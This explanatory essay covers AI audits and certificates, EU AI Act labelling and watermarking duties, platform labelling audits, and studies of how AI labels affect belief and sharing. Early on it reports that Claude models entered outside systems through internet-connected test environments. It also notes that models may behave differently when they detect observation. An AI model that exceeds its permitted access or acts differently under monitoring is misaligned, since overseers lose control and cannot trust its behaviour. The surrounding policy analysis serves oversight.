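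Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample models' behaviour when the models do not detect that they are being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling real conversations does not reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right about different risks. Samples of real use could support a claim about how often a known fault occurs, but they would probably not reveal a rare catastrophic failure in time to prevent it.

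### What an auditor could certify today

An auditor can already check whether a company's safety reviews came before its launches by choosing 20 model releases at random and asking for the dated approval of each. The auditor can also rerun a published test on a named version of a model and confirm that the safeguards described in the system card are switched on in the product.

Some of the worst recent incidents involved faults that are easy to check for. Claude models could enter outside systems because their test environments were connected to the internet. An inspector can test for such a connection without knowing anything about the model's intentions. A certificate that the environments were isolated on a given date would have been narrow, but it would have covered that fault.

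No auditor can currently certify that a frontier model is safe in general. Krywko writes that there is no standard for a rigorous audit and a shortage of qualified people. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. He also thinks documents are nearly useless without access to the staff who wrote them.

An honest certificate would have to be specific. It could state that on 3 November an outside laboratory sent a named version of the model, with its safeguards on, 3,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, and that the model refused 2,970. The hospital in the first example would find that statement less reassuring than a green tick, but would learn that the test had not covered X-rays.

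### Who pays, and who can afford it

Auditors who depend on the company they examine may become lenient, as the TRUSTe case and the fraudulent PIP breast implants suggest. In AI, auditors could depend on the company socially as well as financially. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators access similar to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, called embedding auditors among the staff "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

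Amodei would let Anthropic redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo regards any right to redact as a fatal concession. That seems too strong, since a full account of how a model helps people make weapons would itself be dangerous. A better safeguard would be to let a government body read the unredacted report and publish how much the company removed. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

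If a regulator assigned auditors and paid them from a levy on all developers, the auditors would have no financial motive to please a client. This would not ease the shortage of experts, and the United States has no regulator to do this.

Another objection is that an audit takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If an audit costs €200,000, it takes 20% of the revenue of a firm that earns €1 million a year and 0.02% of the revenue of one that earns €1 billion. A small firm that forgoes the audit loses customers for lacking the badge, if the effect on unlabelled systems in *Beyond Black Boxes* carries over to real purchases. Desai suggests matching the demands to the risk. That works for a start-up selling a scheduling assistant, but a small firm whose model could help design a pathogen needs the expensive audit however little it earns.

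Without badges, the hospital would still need a way to judge X-ray software that it can't test on hundreds of thousands of images, and its insurer would still need a way to price the risk. Insurers may be better than certifiers at keeping badges reliable, because an insurer that trusts a worthless badge pays the resulting claims. But this gives insurers no reason to worry about harms that nobody can sue over, or about disasters whose losses exceed their cover.

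A badge is also easier to defend when a substantive obligation backs it. Of the schemes in the table, only the CE mark has such an obligation, because a high-risk system that fails the requirements may not be sold, though self-assessment weakens the effect. For frontier models, lawmakers could start with duties that inspectors can already check, such as isolating test environments, keeping safeguards on in the released product and reporting incidents within a set number of days. Developers could then compete for certificates that cover more, and the minimum duties would still protect customers who misread a certificate.

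## Labels on AI-generated content: the duties and their reach

A label on an AI-generated video has a narrower purpose than a safety badge. It indicates how somebody made the video, not whether the video is true or harmless. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act makes such labels compulsory in some cases and divides the work between two parties. The provider, such as the company behind a video generator, must mark whatever the system produces so that software can recognise it as AI-made. The deployer, such as an advertising agency that uses the generator, must openly disclose deepfakes and some kinds of text. (Article 50 also has rules for chatbots and for systems that read emotions or sort people by their biometric data.)

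The agency cannot rely on the provider's mark, because people watching the video would not see it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state this explicitly, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Who has to disclose what

A deepfake, under the Act, is an image, recording or video made or altered with AI that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic to somebody. The European Commission counts as deepfakes a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff and an advertisement that makes a product look better than it is, but not a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower. A video that would fool only the children in its likely audience can be a deepfake, because the standard is not an average viewer.

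For text, the duty covers only what a deployer publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. It does not apply if a person has properly reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it, so a newspaper can publish an AI-written article without a label once an editor has approved it. A quick grammar check or a review by another AI system does not count as proper review. The exemption replaces the label with a named person or organisation that readers can hold responsible, which is arguably more useful to them.

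Deepfakes in films, satire and other evidently creative works must still be disclosed, but in a way that does not spoil the work. A gallery can disclose them in an exhibition leaflet.

Two large groups have no disclosure duty under Article 50 of the AI Act. The first is people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The European Commission's examples include individuals who post deepfakes on social media, but anyone who regularly earns money from such posts is not exempt. The second is platforms such as Instagram, which are not deployers when they only distribute other people's content. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, but the Act does not require it.

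The Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce systemic risks, such as harm to elections. It lists prominent markings on deceptive fakes as one measure they could take. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) describes such marking as a clear expectation but not a direct legal obligation.

### Two kinds of invisible mark

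The Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026 to help firms meet both duties. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) found that no single marking technique was good enough in most cases, so firms that sign it must put two marks on images, audio, video and formatted documents such as PDFs.

One way to mark AI-generated content is with signed metadata. Metadata is information stored alongside the content in a file, like the date a camera attaches to a photograph. The provider records that AI made or altered the content, adds the time and signs the record cryptographically so that software can detect tampering. The best-known format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group.

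The signature protects the record but does not keep it attached to the picture. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms commonly strip these signals after upload.

The other mark is a watermark, a pattern in the pixels or sound that people cannot notice but a detector can find. A watermark can survive a screenshot because it is part of the picture. Heavy editing can weaken it, and an attacker can try to remove it by having another AI model redraw the image. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) describes Google's support for C2PA alongside its own watermark, SynthID.

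Plain text has nowhere to store metadata, so the code requires only a watermark, and only for texts of at least 200 tokens. Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models work with, and 200 tokens is about 150 English words. One way to watermark text is to use a secret key to split the possible next tokens into two halves at each step, and make the model slightly favour one half. A detector with the key then counts the favoured tokens.

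Suppose favoured tokens make up 50% of ordinary text and 60% of watermarked text. These are the chances that ordinary text would reach the watermarked level by luck:

| Passage | Favoured tokens expected in watermarked text | Chance that ordinary text has as many |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 30 | 10% |
| 200 tokens | 120 | 0.3% |
| 200 tokens, half of them rewritten by a person | 110 | 9% |

For passages of 50 tokens, a detector sensitive enough to catch the typical watermarked text would also wrongly flag one in ten passages written by people. Detection is almost as unreliable when half of a longer passage has been rewritten. The code lets providers restrict text detectors to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers, because the results can be misleading. A 100-word fake product review does not need a mark.

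Marks must, as far as is technically feasible, survive compression, cropping, printing and scanning, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back. Providers test this with their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist, so early claims of robustness will be hard to compare.

A mark also needs a detector that people can use. Signatories must offer one, generally free, and have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. One option is to put a readable signpost in the content showing which company's detector to try. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported in August 2026 that it had found detectors for six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one of them.

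### The visible label and the EU icons

A visible label must appear by the time people first see or hear the content. Under the code, they must be able to recognise it without clicking on anything. It could be in the top right corner of an image or near the headline of an article. A video needs the label at the start, after any advertising break and, where possible, at regular intervals, since many people will see only a clip. An audio recording needs a short spoken notice at the beginning.

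For creative works, the code's examples include the closing credits, which is odd, because by then the audience has already watched the deepfake.

The Commission's AI Office designed three free icons for these labels. The basic icon has only the letters "AI", and a deployer can add its own text or a link to more detail. The second icon adds "generated" to the letters, for content that AI made entirely, and the third adds "modified", for content that AI partly altered.

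In user tests in several EU countries, people noticed all the designs, but those with a word beside the letters scored significantly better on noticeability and clarity. This makes sense, because "AI" on a photograph could mean that the sky was replaced or that the person shown doesn't exist. Even so, the code only encourages deployers to add the word. The tests measured whether people noticed and understood the icon. The next section covers whether it changes what they believe or share.

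Deployers can use their own equivalent label instead of the icons. The drafters probably had little choice, since a single design would have to work on posters, podcasts, television and websites, and many broadcasters already have disclosure practices. People may therefore have to learn several labels. Meta signed the code but warned against a growing array of labels "overwhelming people", according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

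Using an EU icon does not establish compliance. A pale grey icon shown for half a second would still break the rule that people must be able to notice it. PayTechLaw notes that the icons cover only the deployer's disclosure duty, so a provider that puts one on every image must still add the invisible marks. Bontcheva and colleagues state that even following the whole code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the law.

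### Dates, fines and what signing earns

Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. Deployers had no grace period. Deepfakes made before 2 August need no label, but a text on a matter of public interest needs one if its deployer publishes it after that date, even if it was generated earlier.

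The maximum fine for breaching these duties is the same as for high-risk AI systems, €15 million or 3% of turnover. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two, so an agency with a turnover of €400,000 risks at most €12,000, which may be less than it earns from a single campaign.

The European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories on 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the part for providers and 219 the part for deployers, so 56 had signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The deployers include Lufthansa, Getty Images and the National Bank of Romania.

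If a firm signs the code, authorities will concentrate on whether it has done what the code requires, and may count that in its favour when they set a fine. A firm that has not signed must show that its own methods are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the code line by line, and can expect more requests for information.

This comes close to a presumption of compliance, and authorities could defer to it as American judges deferred to employers' procedures. An inspector could confirm that a provider applies two marks and never check how many of its images still carry either mark after a week online. The code lets inspectors check this, because signatories must test their marks under realistic conditions and give authorities access to the detectors. The effect depends largely on whether inspectors use those detectors or only read the paperwork.

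### How much platforms label

Besides the EU, China and California also have legal duties to mark or disclose AI content, according to Rijsbosch and colleagues. In March 2026 Indicator reported that rules in India, South Korea and Vietnam were approved or about to take effect. Wherever a provider adds a mark, most people will see a label only if a platform reads the mark and displays one.

Auditors have used two methods to test whether platforms label AI-generated content. Some upload content they know to be AI-generated and check whether it gets a label. Others collect posts already circulating and judge which ones are fakes.

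| Audit | Method | Share that the platform labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts of AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube | 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, posted on the same platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, uploads | Output of ten AI tools, with standard provenance signals, on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube | 61% |
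| Rijsbosch and colleagues, circulating posts | Experts examined 500 of 10,722 posts that the researchers had found with keywords about AI and systemic risks | 33% of deepfakes |

Uploads are the easier test because the auditors were not trying to hide anything. In the 2026 study, the files carried the signals that platforms are supposed to look for, yet platforms still missed about four in ten. In the March audit, the outcome depended on the tool, the platform and even the device used for the upload. Toolmakers are partly to blame. Meta did not seem to be adding C2PA metadata to images from its own AI app, although it sits on the coalition's steering committee. But LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, according to the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Reliable labelling is therefore possible when toolmakers and platforms cooperate.

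The deepfakes in circulation matter more, and they had reached a median of 160,000 views. The 33% counts only labels that the platform applied, so posters may have labelled some of the rest themselves. But experts can count only the fakes they recognise. If the most convincing ones escaped both the experts and the platforms, the true share labelled by platforms is lower.

Platforms seem to be improving. All except Instagram labelled a larger share in Indicator's second audit than in its first. Earlier studies found that most labels came from the people posting. One August 2025 study of automated AI accounts on TikTok found that creators had labelled 30% of posts and TikTok 1%. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms now apply a larger share of the labels themselves. None of these audits shows the full effect of the AI Act, since all were published before the grace period for existing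 tools ended.

### People who mean to deceive

A high overall labelling rate could hide a failure to label the most dangerous content. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 realistic fakes come from people with no intent to deceive and 100 come from swindlers. If 95% of the first group and 5% of the second have a label, an audit would find an overall rate of 86%. Yet 95 of the swindlers' 100 fakes would have no label, and viewers used to seeing labels might trust those fakes more because they lacked one.

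The disclosure duty has little effect on fraudsters, because nobody who sets out to cheat people will disclose that their content is AI-generated. The marking duty can reach some of them, because the tool adds the mark whatever the user wants. If a fraudster makes a fake video of a bank manager with a mainstream tool, the video will carry a watermark, though a careful fraudster will look for a tool that adds no marks.

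Free and open-source systems are not exempt from Article 50. But somebody who runs such a system on their own computer may be able to switch off the watermarking. Under the code, signatories that release open-source systems are asked only to warn users in the documentation against tampering with metadata marks.

Even when a scammer carelessly leaves the watermark in a video, it protects people only if someone checks for it. Few people will run a detector on a video of their bank manager. The platform that delivers the video is much better placed to check, but it is the only party in the chain with no duty under Article 50. Requiring large platforms to read standard marks and show a label would close this gap more cheaply than any improvement to the icon. Regulators could test compliance as the auditors did, by uploading marked files and counting how many are labelled.

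### Duties aimed at the harm

Some deepfakes do harm without deceiving anyone. If somebody puts a classmate's face into a pornographic video, she suffers even if every viewer knows it is fake, so an accurate label would do little for her. She needs a law against making or sharing the video, and a quick way to have it taken down.

Under the AI Act, labelling an unlawful deepfake does not make it lawful. The European Commission names child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images and misleading advertising as examples of deepfakes that can be unlawful even when labelled. A platform that receives a complaint must judge the content's legality without regard to the label.

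Fraud depends on deception, so a label would help if there were one, but liability works even without it. Suppose a bank handles 10,000 large transfers a year, and its customers lose €100,000 to callers who imitate a relative's or a manager's voice. Phoning customers back before each transfer would cost the bank €2 a time, or €20,000 a year, and prevent the losses. If customers bear the losses, the bank has little financial reason to make the calls. If the bank must refund half, the calls save it €50,000 in refunds, without anyone having to detect the fake voice.

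Laws against harm also have limits. Police usually act only after the damage is done, and they have to find an offender who may be anonymous or abroad. Such laws also have to define the harm, and many misleading fakes fall outside any sensible definition. A realistic picture of a flood that never happened may not defraud or defame anyone. A ban broad enough to catch it would probably also catch films and satire, so requiring disclosure is more proportionate in such cases.

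The provider's marks can also help enforce the laws against harm. Under the code, anyone who submits content to a signatory's detector can ask for a digitally signed result that includes the time and a fingerprint of the file. The classmate could send that result to the platform or the police as evidence that the video is fake. The metadata may name the AI system that made the video, but the European Commission advises against processing information about the creator for this purpose. Investigators would therefore still have to identify the person by other means. A negative result would not prove that the video is real, because the mark may have been lost.

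Having both kinds of law carries a political risk. Legislators who have passed a labelling rule may feel they have dealt with deepfakes, much as people in the carbon tax experiments were less willing to support a tax once a nudge was on offer. Enforcement could also come to focus on labelling, because a reputable agency with a badly placed icon is easier to find than an anonymous service that sells sexual deepfakes. An authority with few investigators would probably protect more people by pursuing the service.

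## What AI labels do to belief, persuasion and sharing

People who see an AI-generated picture in a post usually want to know whether the post is true, but an AI label only indicates how the picture was made. A charity may illustrate an accurate report with an AI image, and a genuine photograph may mislead people if its caption is false. People who use the label to decide whether a post is true let it replace their own judgement, much as some American refrigerator buyers relied on the Energy Star badge instead of working out running costs.

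### True and false claims, with and without AI images

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 adults in the United States and the EU 24 imitation social media posts and asked whether they believed each claim. Half of the claims were true. Half of the true claims and half of the false ones came with an AI-generated image, and the rest with a human-made one. A control group saw no labels. A labelling group saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image. A mislabelling group saw the same label, but it was missing from a third of the AI images and wrongly applied to a third of the human-made ones.

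People seem to have taken a label as a sign that a claim was false, and sometimes a missing label as a sign that it was true, rather than thinking harder about the claim's accuracy.

| Post | Example of a claim | Belief in the groups that saw labels |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | A migrant mob stormed a hospital in Birmingham | Down about 3 points |
| True claim, AI image | Lady Gaga will appear in the second season of *Wednesday* | Down about 5 points |
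| False claim, human-made image | Somebody saw an unknown species in Chernobyl | Up about 3 points |
| True claim, human-made image | People tried to save ballots from arson in Vancouver, Washington | No clear change |

Only the top row shows the intended effect. People correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. The figures in the next two rows are approximate because they are calculated from the study's regression estimates.

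Since the labels helped with some posts and hurt with others, the researchers also measured how well people could tell true claims from false ones overall. Counting correct rejections is not enough, because somebody who believes nothing rejects every false claim. They used sensitivity, a measure from signal detection theory:

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

H, the hit rate, is the share of true claims that a person believes, and FA, the false alarm rate, is the share of false claims they believe. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Someone who believes true and false claims equally often has a d' of 0.

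The average d', a measure of how well people tell true claims from false ones, was 0.47 in the control group and 0.41 in the two groups that saw labels. Someone who believes 40.7% of the true claims and 24.0% of the false ones scores 0.47, while someone who believes 39.5% of the true claims and 25.0% of the false ones scores 0.41. The drop therefore amounts to about one more mistake per hundred claims. If the labels had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

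The result also depends on the mix of posts. In the experiment, claims with AI images were false as often as the others, so someone who disbelieved every labelled post and believed the rest would have scored 0. On a real platform, AI images may accompany false claims more often. Based on the table's figures, labels improve people's judgements of posts with AI images if more than about five in eight of those posts are false. That calculation leaves out the extra belief in false claims with human-made images.

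People kept relying on the labels even when some were wrong. False claims with AI images fooled people more often in the mislabelling group than in the labelling group, as one would expect if people trusted AI images that had lost their label. But many people also doubted the labels. In the labelling group, 67% said they had noticed AI images without a label, although every label was correct.

### The implied truth effect

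When some items carry a warning, items without one can become more credible. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect*. In one experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had introduced after the 2016 election. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants who saw no tags gave false headlines an average rating of 0.220. Participants who saw tags gave the tagged false headlines 0.187 and the untagged ones 0.229.

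A follow-up experiment asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. It used a red "FALSE" stamp, which was harder to miss.

| What participants saw | False headlines stamped "FALSE" | Unstamped false headlines | Unstamped true headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stamps | – | 29.8% | 40.9% |
| "FALSE" on three quarters of false headlines | 16.1% | 36.2% | 44.5% |
| Also "TRUE" on three quarters of true headlines | 13.7% | 26.9% | 35.2% |

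When only "FALSE" stamps were used, 38% of participants thought that unstamped headlines had passed a check. With both "TRUE" and "FALSE" stamps, 16% thought so, and the implied truth effect disappeared. But the "TRUE" stamps also made people less willing to share true headlines that nobody had checked.

By these figures, the "FALSE" stamps reduce the overall sharing of false headlines only if checkers stamp more than about 32% of them. At 32%, the overall sharing rate is 0.32 × 16.1% + 0.68 × 36.2% = 29.8%, the same as with no stamps.

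Readers can reasonably draw some conclusion from a missing warning. Suppose that half of all headlines are false, and that checkers mark three quarters of the false ones and none of the true ones. Out of 100 headlines, 50 true and 12.5 false ones stay unmarked, so an unmarked headline has an 80% chance of being true. The warnings therefore help a reader who knows what share of false headlines the checkers catch.

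The harm comes from readers overestimating how many false headlines the checkers mark. If the checkers mark only 20% but readers assume 60%, readers give an unmarked headline a 71% chance of being true. Their average belief in false headlines then rises from 50% to 57%, even though they dismiss every marked one.

Labels on AI images can also have the side effect of raising belief in unlabelled images. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six of them with AI images. Two thirds of the participants saw labels on three of the six. The labels lowered people's belief that the pictured event had happened by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.27 standard deviations. Belief in the unlabelled images rose by 0.019, about a fifth as much. The rise was clear only for genuine photographs, where more belief is desirable. For unlabelled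 AI images it was 0.011, which could be due to chance.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which reports two survey experiments with 11,044 people, found that labelling only some content made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

On the German figures, labels lower average belief in AI images as long as platforms label more than about one in six of them. In the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, platforms had labelled a third of the deepfakes in circulation, which would be enough. But scammers' fakes are the least likely to be labelled, so they could become more convincing even while average belief in AI images falls.

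The "TRUE" stamps suggest that marking genuine content too could be a remedy. YouTube already displays "Captured with a camera" when a video's metadata confirm it. The EU's icons cover only AI content.

### Arguments and opinions

Labels seem to matter much less when AI is used to argue for something. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

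The message raised support by 9.74 points on average. Readers who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than those who saw no label, with a plausible range from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more. The label is therefore unlikely to have removed as much as a fifth of the message's effect. It also made no clear difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. About 95% of the people who saw the label accepted that an AI had written the message, so disbelief in the label does not explain these results.

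Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, used a random sample of 3,861 British adults, which represents the public better than the volunteer panels in most of these studies. Participants read an imitation BBC article about universal basic income, and half of them saw a note at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated it.

The note lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.096 on a four-point scale. It did not change support for the policy or general concern about misinformation. Among participants who read a short explanation of generative AI before the article, perceived accuracy fell only about a third as much as among the others, so unfamiliarity with the technology may have caused much of the drop.

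### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers measured. A photograph is evidence that an event happened, and learning that an AI made the picture removes that evidence. An argument for paying student athletes is equally good whoever wrote it, so a reader has less reason to discount it on learning that an AI did. Wang and colleagues suggest that people's policy opinions are also more stable than their impressions of an article. Stability cannot be the whole explanation, because the Americans in the other study changed their opinions by nearly 10 points and the label still made no difference.

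The effect of an AI label also depends on the medium, though less predictably. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which disclosing AI use reduced trust. It also cites a study in which people liked identical paintings less when they believed an AI had made them. But in *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) found that an AI label had no reliable effect on how much 254 people enjoyed very short stories or how creative they found them. Readers did assume that the stories with a human label had taken far longer to write. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect on enjoyment.

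According to ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*, Lin and Zhang found that an AI label made correct posts less credible and false ones more credible. Their 433 participants rated eight posts about food safety and disease in the style of the Chinese platform Weibo. Höltervennhoff and colleagues, however, found that labels made false claims with AI images less credible.

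Some readers may associate AI with technical expertise when reading text and with fakery when looking at pictures. That would not explain why the correct posts lost credibility, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

The evidence on label wording is mixed. In the German study, "AI-generated" and "Misleading" lowered belief equally, but both labels came with a sentence explaining that the post contained AI-generated media. Pawelczyk and colleagues compare their result with an American experiment in which "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "Manipulated" by 0.27. The message experiment described its author as an "expert" AI model, which is more flattering than any label a platform is likely to use.

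In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (October 2026) recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people as they viewed real and AI-generated faces. The faces were labelled "Made with AI" or "Made by a human", or had no label, and some of the labels were wrong. Brain responses to real and AI-generated faces did not clearly differ. An early brain response tended to be larger when there was a label, and a later response tended to be larger when the label was wrong, but the plausible range for each effect just included zero.

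The eye movements gave clearer results. When an AI-generated face had a label, people's eyes paused on it about 4% more often, but each pause was about 5% shorter. The researchers had chosen AI-generated faces that an earlier group of 169 online raters could recognise as artificial, which may have helped people notice a wrong label. They did not test trust, and the extra pauses may not have improved anyone's judgement.

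### What survey experiments leave out

These experiments probably exaggerate how much labels affect ordinary users. Höltervennhoff and colleagues told participants to identify posts with false claims, whereas people scrolling through a feed spend a few seconds on each post and may never notice the label. Nutrition labels had far smaller effects in French supermarkets than in the laboratory. The implied truth effect could also be smaller outside experiments, since it too depends on people noticing labels.

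Other features of the experiments could bias the results in either direction. Participants see the labels once, for about ten minutes, whereas users will see them for years and may learn what they mean or stop looking at them. Researchers also had trouble finding true claims with AI images. Höltervennhoff and colleagues made theirs by rewriting the captions of false posts, and these rewritten posts may be less typical than the others.

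Participants' answers about sharing are hypothetical. Pennycook and colleagues cite evidence that the headlines people say they would share are also the ones Twitter users shared most, but this does not establish that a warning would reduce real sharing as much as it reduces stated willingness to share. Attitudes are also changing, and both policy experiments date from mid-2024, when just over half of the British participants had heard little or nothing about generative AI.

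A platform could answer many of these questions by hiding its AI labels from a random group of users for a few months and comparing what each group shared and reported. The EU's disclosure duty would now complicate such a test in Europe, at least for labels that the law requires.

### Labels as a right to know

A label can be worth having even if it changes nobody's beliefs. A vegetarian wants to know that a sweet contains gelatine, even though knowing does not change the taste. Similarly, someone may prefer to buy pictures from human illustrators, or want to know whether a machine wrote a politician's letter. After the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 75.7% of the participants who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms, and 13.5% did not. Gallegos and colleagues note that labels may help people decide what to read or watch, but their study did not test this.

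*Understanding AI transparency* (Helberger, Miotto and Cools, 2026) separates the aim of informing people from the aims of improving their judgement and giving them more control. A label meant to inform is good if people notice it and understand it correctly. The European Commission tested its icons for both.

A plain "AI-generated" label often fails that test. Helberger and colleagues report that people tend to assume AI made the whole work, even when a person wrote the text and used AI only to edit it. This gives deployers a reason to prefer the EU icons that add a word to the letters "AI".

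Labels also disadvantage people who honestly disclose their use of AI. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports that labels made people less willing to believe and share posts, even when the claims were true. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which labelled posts attracted less engagement, which gives creators a reason not to disclose. A newspaper that labels its AI illustrations may therefore lose readers to one that uses them without labels.

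Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend telling users that a label means only that AI made the content, but this explanation may not be enough to prevent misunderstanding. In the sharing experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, 38% of people thought that unstamped headlines had passed a check, even though they were told in the instructions that those headlines might be unchecked.

Helberger and colleagues suggest a setting that hides AI-generated posts. This would serve the right to know more directly, because people could act on the information without having to decide what it implies about the truth of a post. The setting would still not hide AI content that had lost its mark or never had one.
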